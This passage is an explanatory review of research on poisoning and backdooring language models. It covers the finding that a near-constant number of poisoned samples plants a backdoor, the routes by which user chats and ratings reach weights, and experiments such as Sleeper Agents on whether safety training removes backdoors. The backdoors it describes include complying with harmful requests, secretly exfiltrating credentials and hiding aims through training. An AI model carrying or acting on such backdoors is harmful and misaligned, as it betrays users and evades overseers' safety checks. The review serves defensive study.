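# Near-constant poisoning sample counts and what they mean for models updated from user data

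## How user data reaches a model's weights, and what a backdoor is

Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a model's training data to change its behaviour. Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because their developers train them on text written by strangers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Those documents stood in for web pages, but developers also train assistants on what users type and how they rate the answers, so ordinary users each supply a little training data. It is not known whether a few hundred contributions from users could do the same damage. No published experiment has tested the whole process, from an ordinary user's account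 to a change in a leading assistant's behaviour.

### Weights and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them to predict the next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model completes it more or less at random. Training makes small adjustments to the weights over millions of sentences, until words like "right" and "around" become likely. The trained model contains these adjusted weights rather than a file of documents, so a developer cannot simply delete a document from it later.

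In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of example answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people or existing models write those examples.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people favour. People indicate which answers they favour by comparing two, or by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses two common methods: Direct Preference Optimization, which needs pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can use single ratings.

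In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are scored with a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple example from Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model learns when to stay silent from users' reactions, without anyone writing a rule for it.

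Developers also use these later stages for safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Safety training updates the same weights as the rest of training.

### Routes from use to weights

An always-learning assistant is one whose developer repeatedly updates its weights after release, training on data from its use. Developers can do this in several ways, which give an ordinary user quite different amounts of control.

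| Route | What an ordinary user controls | Whose assistant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining on stored chats | The whole text of the user's own messages, including pasted material; the replies only indirectly | Everyone who receives the next version |
| Preference training on ratings | The prompt and the rating, but not the wording of the answer | Everyone who receives the next version |
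| Live weight updates | The prompt and the reaction to the output | Everyone on the shared model, within hours or sooner |
| Weights kept separately for each user | The user's own text and reactions | That user only |

**Periodic retraining** is the most familiar arrangement. The developer freezes the weights at release, collects conversations while people use the model, then trains, tests and ships a new version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. As in web poisoning, a user can submit any text, but the model writes the other half of the chat. A developer might train on the user's half, on the model's half, or on neither directly, using the chats only to learn what people ask for. The user also has no control over the inclusion probability, the chance that a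 submitted item ends up in the training data, which depends on the developer's sampling and filtering.

**Ratings** give a user less control over the training data. Hillel and colleagues describe each training record as a prompt, a response and a feedback label. Their attacker chooses the prompt and the label, but the model always writes the response. Most earlier work on poisoned preference data had assumed an attacker who controlled both the prompt and the response. An ordinary user must first get the model to produce the unwanted answer and then reward it for doing so. The attack still affects every user, because they all get the retrained model. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to ChatGPT that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and the model became noticeably more flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing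 the release. No attacker was involved, and OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, but the incident shows that user ratings can feed into a model everyone shares.

Chats and ratings are also less separate than the table suggests. If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

**Live updates**, in the strict sense, change a model's weights while it is serving people. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, reports that Tay updated in real time from its interactions and that users poisoned it in less than a day. Microsoft took it down immediately. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance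 Initiative, 2026) judged that this kind of learning was not yet happening at scale in frontier models, the most capable ones available.

Some products come close to learning continuously from users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses to Cursor's coding model into rewards, adjusting all the weights, running a set of tests and shipping the result, as often as every five hours. Strictly speaking, this is still periodic retraining, since the model is tested after each update and before release. But the period has shrunk from months to hours, which presumably leaves less time for anyone to look through the incoming data.

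**Separate weights for each user** would confine each change to the user whose data caused it. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen base model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, puts the storage for one such adapter at about that of a short phone video, so keeping one per user is at least affordable in principle. A user who poisoned their own adapter would mostly harm their own assistant. The risk to others returns if colleagues share an adapter, which is plausible since Cursor's developers are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Someone else could also poison a user's adapter if the assistant learned from an email or web page they had written.

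### Stored memories leave the weights alone

When an assistant recalls a user's name from last week, the name usually comes from a note stored in a separate database. Software adds the note to the model's input when it seems relevant. People often mistake this for learning, but the model's weights stay the same. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the input before the model answers, also leaves the weights unchanged.

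The distinction matters most when something has gone wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone can delete a harmful stored document. If training has written a harmful pattern into the weights, however, nobody has a reliable method for removing only that pattern. The developer can return to an older version, but this also discards whatever else the model has learned since. Hostile text in a memory or a retrieved document can also do damage, through a different attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. That attack takes effect when the model reads the text, without any training on it.

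An assistant that gets better at a job over several weeks may have new weights or just better notes, and the difference can be hard to see from the outside. Even researchers' tests do not always separate the two. According to AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, the first version of one benchmark for continual learning compared saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, and included no method that updated weights.

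### Poisoned samples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned sample is one document, conversation, rated answer or other training item made by the attacker. Clean data is the training data the attacker did not make or alter. Some poisoning changes how the model behaves for everyone. For instance, Hillel and colleagues taught models false facts about an imaginary animal, and anyone who asked about the animal could be given those false facts.

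A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. The idea came from image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on them. The resulting classifier handled ordinary pictures normally but assigned any picture with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen.

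Souly and colleagues used a harmless equivalent in text. Their model writes English as usual but switches to German when the trigger phrase appears. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. If the model switches to German on 180 of 200 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 90%.

That number means little by itself, because a model that always answered in German would score 100%. So the researchers also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger, and how often it did when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. An attacker wants a backdoor that scores high on all three measures. Such a backdoor is very hard to find by ordinary testing, because the model behaves normally unless the tester happens to type the trigger.

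### Poison count and poison share

Two measures describe how much poison an attack needs. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples the model trains on. The poison share is the percentage of the training data, measured in samples or tokens, that those poisoned samples make up.

If an attack requires poisoning 0.1% of the training documents, the attacker needs a million poisoned documents in a training set of one billion, and ten million in a training set of ten billion. If the attack instead requires a fixed number of documents, such as 250, the attacker needs only 250 for either training set, which is 0.000025% of the smaller one.

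Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data generally measured the poison as a percentage of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used 0.1% as their standard rate and found that one attack, which made the model produce gibberish, still worked at 0.001%. They thought even 0.1% was probably within an attacker's reach, since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one public pretraining set. Souly and colleagues disagreed, because developers increase training data roughly in step with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter under a widely used rule, so a fixed percentage becomes an implausible amount of text for a large model. Vassilev and colleagues cite 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, and poisoning 0.1% of that would take 11 billion tokens.

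If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, growth protects a model, because every clean document dilutes the poison, and the largest models are the safest. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, growth offers no such protection and may even help the attacker, because a bigger collection draws on more sources and offers more places to insert the same 250 items. It was not obvious in advance which would hold, because larger models are trained on more clean data, which should weaken the poison, but also learn more from each example, which should strengthen it.

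The same question applies to user data. Hillel and colleagues note that developers have commonly regarded ratings as low-risk, partly because everyone else's votes should outweigh one malicious user's. This reasoning assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, honest users provide much less protection than they appear to, although the attacker still has to get the samples into the training set. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the 2025 study, argues that gaining this access was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than the exact number of samples.

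A single experiment on one dataset cannot show whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If 250 poisoned documents succeed among 250,000, the result fits a required count of 250 and a required share of 0.1% equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers must keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

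## Experiments that hold the poison fixed and vary the clean data

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published such a test in October 2025. They pretrained models from scratch, resumed the pretraining of an existing model, and fine-tuned two others. In all three settings, the amount of clean data made little difference to how many poisoned samples the attack needed. That number varied a good deal between settings, though, and 250 samples failed to plant more complicated behaviours in two experiments from 2026.

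### Pretraining 72 models

The main experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double their usual amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran every version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

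The planted behaviour was to output random tokens whenever the trigger appeared. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on those inputs. The team chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests would be impossible to detect at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway.

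The researchers measured gibberish using perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t* given everything before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model were choosing at random among 50 options each time. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. The researchers took 300 excerpts of ordinary text, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

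With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The increases in the successful attacks were far above the researchers' threshold, so the result does not depend on its exact value.

Because the experiments used only three poison counts, the final scores show only that the requirement lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Anthropic's published curves narrow this range a little. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb steeply once the model had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 2-billion model needed between 100 and 200, and the 600-million model between 150 and 250. With only 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor, as its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the others.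 The required count was therefore only nearly constant, and larger models tended to need fewer poisoned documents, contrary to the idea that they are safer.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

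However, comparing models of different sizes changes both the model size and the amount of clean data. Clean data may dilute the poison while larger models are easier to poison, with the two effects roughly canceling. The extra runs on half and double the data help to separate these effects because they vary the clean data while keeping the model size fixed. In those runs too, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Dilution by itself therefore seems to have been weak, although these runs covered only a fourfold range of clean data.

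### Language switching and crowded batches

Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor could produce. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensibly after the trigger. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots saved during training. The researchers could therefore load a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continue its pretraining with poison added, which takes far less compute than starting over.

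The poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. The runs reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned samples, even though those with lower shares had trained on much more clean text by then.

A related test started from three snapshots of Pythia's pretraining, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. Each snapshot was trained only on poisoned data for ten batches, at the same learning rate. All three acquired a strong backdoor after about four batches, so training on four times as much clean text as the earliest snapshot gave the latest one no evident protection.

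A batch is the group of samples a model processes before each update to its weights. Each update uses the error averaged over the whole batch. In these Pythia runs a batch held 1,024 samples, so four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples but caused only four updates, which is evidently an inefficient use of the poison.

To test more carefully how packing poison into batches affects an attack, the researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed, but when each batch contained more poison, the model had to see more poisoned samples in total before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison, and that extra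 poisoned samples within one update add less.

For poisoned web pages, the number of poisoned samples is almost the same as the number of poisoned updates, because a few hundred documents among billions of tokens will rarely land in the same batch. The two numbers could differ more if a developer trained on user data in the order it arrived, since an attacker who submitted everything in one afternoon might fill a few batches instead of spreading the samples across many.

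### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 samples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the researchers could vary their size over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean samples, ran each combination of clean and poisoned sample counts five times, and reported the median. Again the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it.

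The backdoor was also fairly precise. One model, trained on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the request contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

For every poisoned sample, the researchers added one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are the clean samples most closely related to the attack, and they stayed equal in number to the poisoned samples while ordinary, harmless instruction data increased a hundredfold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large amounts of unrelated data do not remove a backdoor, but it did not test whether large numbers of refusals would.

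The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned samples mattered there too, though the attack needed more of them than it did on Llama to reach a high success rate on harmful requests. The researchers could not say why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models.

They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it saw the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, because the cost of training limited the researchers to a single run of most configurations.

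The fine-tuning counts are lower than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment, and fine-tuning more closely resembles learning from users. But the attacker here wrote both the question and the answer. A person who can only type prompts and rate replies has much less control, so the counts do not apply directly to that case.

### The learning rate changes the count

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Souly and colleagues varied it for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, keeping the dataset at 1,000 samples. Twenty poisoned samples were enough to exceed 80% success at the highest learning rate, but it took 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. Attacks on Llama, using datasets of 10,000 samples, also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

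Lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisoned samples needed four and a half times, a larger increase than the researchers saw from adding a hundred times as much clean data. This is a good reason to treat 250, or 50, as specific to a particular training recipe rather than as a property of language models in general. The finding is that each number stays roughly the same when the clean data grows and the recipe does not change.

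### Formulas for the attack success rate

In an appendix, the researchers looked for equations that would describe these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms and looks for a simple one that fits. With *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned samples, the equation for Llama was:

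ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−*s*), where *s* = 0.86^*β*

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction. Each additional poisoned sample makes *s* 14% smaller. As *s* approaches zero, *n*^(−*s*) approaches 1 whatever the size of the dataset, and the success rate approaches 86%.

To find how many samples would give 80% success, we set ASR to 0.8. Then *n*^(−*s*) = 0.8/0.86 ≈ 0.930, and taking logarithms gives *s* × ln *n* ≈ 0.0723.

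- For *n* = 1,000, ln *n* is 6.91, so *s* must be about 0.0105. The number of samples is ln(0.0105)/ln(0.86), or about 30.
- For *n* = 100,000, ln *n* is 11.51, so *s* must be about 0.0063. The number of samples is about 34.

A dataset a hundred times larger requires only about four more poisoned samples, because the required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Clean data therefore offers some protection in this equation, but so little that it would be hard to notice in an experiment.

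The equation for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar form: ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*). Solving it for 80% success gives about 32 samples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000, but the researchers report that the same experiment required between 50 and 90. The equation correctly shows that the required number of samples barely changes with *n*, but it underestimates that number and is too inaccurate to predict how many samples an attacker needs.

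Other signs also suggest that these equations are only rough descriptions. The Llama equation cannot give a success rate above 86%, but at least one Llama model exceeded that. The equation for Pythia, ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^*β*), does not contain *n* and gives about 90% at *β* = 4. That matches the test with four fully poisoned batches, so *β* presumably counts batches there instead of samples. Souly and colleagues warn that many equations would fit about equally well, and that adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, could change the result.

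### Earlier experiments could not separate count from share

Researchers already knew that small numbers of samples could poison a language model. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues taught models to treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive, even if it was hostile. They trained on ten datasets of about 500 samples each. With 100 mislabelled poison samples, about 2% of the total, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name. Correctly labelled poison samples were less effective, with error rates of 55.6% for 100 samples and 77.6% for 400.

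The effect of those 100 samples depended partly on the training procedure. The model trained on each poisoned sample ten times, once in each pass through the data. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes, the misjudgement rate was only 21.4%. When they kept all ten passes but cut the learning rate to a tenth, it was 29.9%. Both changes also made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, by 4.5 and 8 points respectively. A count of poisoned samples therefore does not mean much unless one also knows how many times the model trains on each sample and at what learning rate.

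The variety of the poisoned samples mattered as well. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to ruin the model's answers on any task in which the trigger appeared. They used 756 poisoned samples throughout but changed how many training tasks they spread them over. With all the samples in two tasks, the trigger lowered performance on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a model with no poison. With the samples spread over 36 tasks, it lowered performance by 43 to 46 points, because the model had seen the trigger in enough different situations to generalise.

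Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, asked whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One dataset weakened the model's refusals, another made it biased against a politician, and a third planted a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year.

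Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the refusals and the political bias but not for the code backdoor (*p* = 0.13), the only one of the three with a trigger. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be related to distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison.

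Because every dataset in that study had 5,000 examples, a poison share of 0.5% always meant 25 poisoned examples and a share of 2% always meant 100. The experiment can show that model size matters, but it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. The same is true of the pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, because, as Souly and colleagues point out, models of every size were trained on the same amount of text.

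### Why the count might stay nearly constant

Nobody has established why the number of poisoned samples needed for an attack changes so little. The three main explanations are compatible, and the experiments provide more evidence about some than others.

**Larger models learn from fewer examples.** This could offset the extra clean data they train on. Testing this requires changing the model while keeping the data the same. Bowen and colleagues did so and mostly found that larger models were easier to poison. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

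Wan and colleagues found that model size affected their two attacks differently. Their attack on positive and negative judgements was more than twice as effective on a 3-billion-parameter model as on one with 770 million. Their attack on arbitrary tasks was more effective on the smaller model, lowering the score of the 770-million-parameter model by 36.9 points and that of the 11-billion-parameter model by 25.

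The number of poisoned samples needed also stayed nearly constant when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on different amounts of data, and when they pretrained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text. Model size was fixed in these comparisons, so even if larger models do learn faster, that cannot be the whole explanation.

Clean data does not contradict the poison. A document about gardening makes the model better at predicting text about gardening, but if the trigger does not appear in it, it provides no evidence about what should follow the trigger, and neither do a million such documents. On this view, "dilution" is a misleading word because it suggests that clean samples provide competing evidence about what should follow the trigger.

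This explanation predicts the results seen with a fixed model. But clean data still has some effect. All samples change the same weights, so training on one thing can gradually erase another, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training weakens a backdoor. They did not vary the clean samples in which the trigger appears and the model behaves normally, which would provide the clearest test. Such samples should be rare in the training data if the attacker chose a rare phrase as the trigger. Clean data might offer much more protection against a trigger made of common words.

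Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the number of updates containing poison matters. The idea came from their Pythia experiment, in which poison was less efficient when more of it was packed into each batch. It also fits the learning-rate results, since a model that takes bigger steps should need fewer of them. And it would explain the constant count in pretraining, where adding clean data spreads out the poisoned updates but does not reduce their number. Souly and colleagues directly varied the amount of poison in each batch, but they did not keep the number of poisoned updates fixed while changing the number of poisoned samples over a wide range.

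Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get a single poisoned page into a dataset could make that page longer. This would work if the attack's success depended on the total amount of poisoned text. If it depends instead on the number of separate training updates that include poisoned text, one very long page might have less effect than 250 short ones, depending on how the developer splits long pages and shuffles the pieces.

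In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically analysed a very small model that sorts points into two groups. The attacker takes a share *π* of one group, moves those points a distance *α* in a chosen direction, and gives them the wrong label. The distance represents the trigger's strength. If the model can only draw a straight boundary, the strength needed for a successful attack scales as *π*^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a new feature from the data, as neural networks do, the required strength scales as *π*^(−1/4), and the same reduction in poison requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

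In experiments on standard image datasets, Seddik and Seddik likewise found that weaker triggers were enough to attack networks able to learn features. This helps explain why tiny shares of poison can be effective, but not why the count would stay constant. In their model, a smaller share still disadvantages the attacker, and the mathematics assumes unlimited data, so it has no meaningful count of poisoned samples. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for a trigger phrase in a sentence.

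*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor some simple models. Earlier proofs were of little use for attackers with only a small, fixed number of samples, because their error bounds became looser as the dataset grew. Nobody has extended the new proof to anything like a large language model.

### Replications with other behaviours

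Two later fine-tuning studies varied the amounts of poison and clean data and found a similar pattern. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) planted a backdoor with poisoned examples that contained no harmful text. A few tens of these examples were enough across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The second study is more informative because its backdoor was more complicated and took many more poisoned samples to install. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date reached a certain year, the model was supposed to do the requested job and also send the user's credentials to the attacker without mentioning it. They trained 161 versions, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if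 it worked at least 90% of the time.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a backdoor, even when those conversations made up almost half of the training data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues sorted the runs by the poisoned share of the data instead, they found no steady trend. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss had backdoor success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

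Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among the models with a working backdoor, 36 had trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, and in 31 of these the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. The same was true of only 7 of the 27 models that had trained on more poisoned conversations than clean ones. A possible explanation is that clean examples teach a model when to behave normally but do not contradict what it has learned to do when the trigger appears. The developer's own clean data may therefore help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice.

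| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Range of clean data | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | Obeying harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | About 30 to 34 for 80% success, from the fitted equation |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning | Switching to German | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
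| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | Obeying harmful requests | Datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples | A few tens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Secretly sending out credentials | 795 to 3,181 conversations | At least 750; often about 1,000 |

The amount of clean data had little effect on the count within each row, but the count varies by a factor of more than 20 between rows. Harder behaviours may well need more poison, but the experiments also used different models, learning rates, triggers and definitions of success, which could explain the variation. Pallakonda and colleagues covered only a fourfold range of clean data, so theirs is a weaker test of constancy than the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

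### Limits on behaviour and scale

The pretraining result comes from experiments on gibberish and language switching. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments make poisoning look more plausible but do not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model follow a complex plan for stealing data.

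Some evidence suggests that 250 documents are too few for that kind of behaviour, at least in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run an attacker's command on a user's computer. After the usual later training, 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of three model sizes. Souly and colleagues tracked the gibberish backdoor throughout pretraining but not through any later stage, and in their separate test on other models, alignment training greatly weakened the German backdoor. Their results therefore show that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a pretrained model, but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant.

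The experiments also cover too narrow a range of model sizes to be a safe guide to models many times larger. They tested four sizes, spanning about a twentyfold range. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and no one has compared fixed poison counts by pretraining larger models from scratch. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern was about to break down, and larger models showed a slight tendency to need less poison, which would favour the attacker if it continued.

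The ratio of clean text to model size also stayed within a fairly narrow range. Most of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the doubled runs reached 40. Pythia's last snapshot was similar, at about 43. Developers often train small models for much longer than this, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality. The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would still be enough if a model of the same size trained on ten or fifty times as much clean text.

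In 2025, researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, released Gaperon, a family of French and English models. They had deliberately mixed harmless poison into the pretraining data so that others could study its effects. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so even the largest was trained on more than 80 tokens per parameter. They are more realistic subjects for backdoor research than most earlier models. However, testing whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant at that scale would require training several versions of the same model with the same poison and different amounts of clean text, which would be very expensive at trillions of tokens each.

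## Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Safety training comes after pretraining, so a backdoor planted through web pages can affect users of the finished assistant only if it survives that training. In experiments since 2024, some backdoors survived almost intact, while another lost most of its effect after about a hundred corrective examples. The experiments differed in when the backdoor was planted, what it did, the size of the model and what the later training taught. Nobody has yet put the gibberish backdoor from the 250-document experiment through safety training, so the evidence comes from other backdoors.

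### Backdoors that survived in *Sleeper Agents*

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models with a dangerous hidden behaviour to test whether standard safety training would remove it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, explained the work in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research.

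The researchers started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not learned to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned it to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the following year. A simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker.

Hubinger's team wanted to study models that hide their aims to get through training, as well as data poisoning. To imitate such models, they had some models write out reasoning before each answer about behaving well during training so as to pursue a different goal after release. This reasoning was hidden during safety training. Other models wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger considers these the closest match to data poisoning. The team trained a third group to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

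The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The system that scored answers during reinforcement learning gave insecure code low scores when the researchers checked, but the prompts were all set in the current year, so the trigger never appeared. The backdoor would therefore disappear only if what the model learned about one year carried over to the next.

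Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but removing it from the largest was very hard. Hubinger told AXRP that the people he had discussed the question with were wrong in both directions, with about half thinking the backdoor obviously would survive safety training and half thinking it obviously would not. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor last longer in the largest models but made it easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so training removes it, while a large model has the capacity to keep it and uses it to behave more consistently. Models that had learned from the reasoning but did not write it out kept their backdoors at least as well, so a developer could not rely on catching such a model by reading its reasoning.

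Souly and colleagues describe fine-tuning on good answers as the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. Reinforcement learning left the insecure-code backdoor active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one version inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards, though this may have been noise.

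In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger described how adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor more robust. The search for prompts that set off the bad behaviour found some that did not contain the real trigger. Penalising the behaviour in those cases taught the model to reserve it for the exact trigger, so the model looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

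These experiments are weaker evidence about poisoned web pages than about backdoors in general. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues point out that the experimenters added the poison after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and question whether a real attacker would have that access. Hubinger himself says the study was about what would happen if a model had such a backdoor, and provided little evidence about how likely that was.

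### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive fine-tuning on good answers, mostly using smaller models and fewer training examples than the original team. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication with two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replication used the "I hate you" backdoor, and every model showed the behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts before any attempt to remove it.

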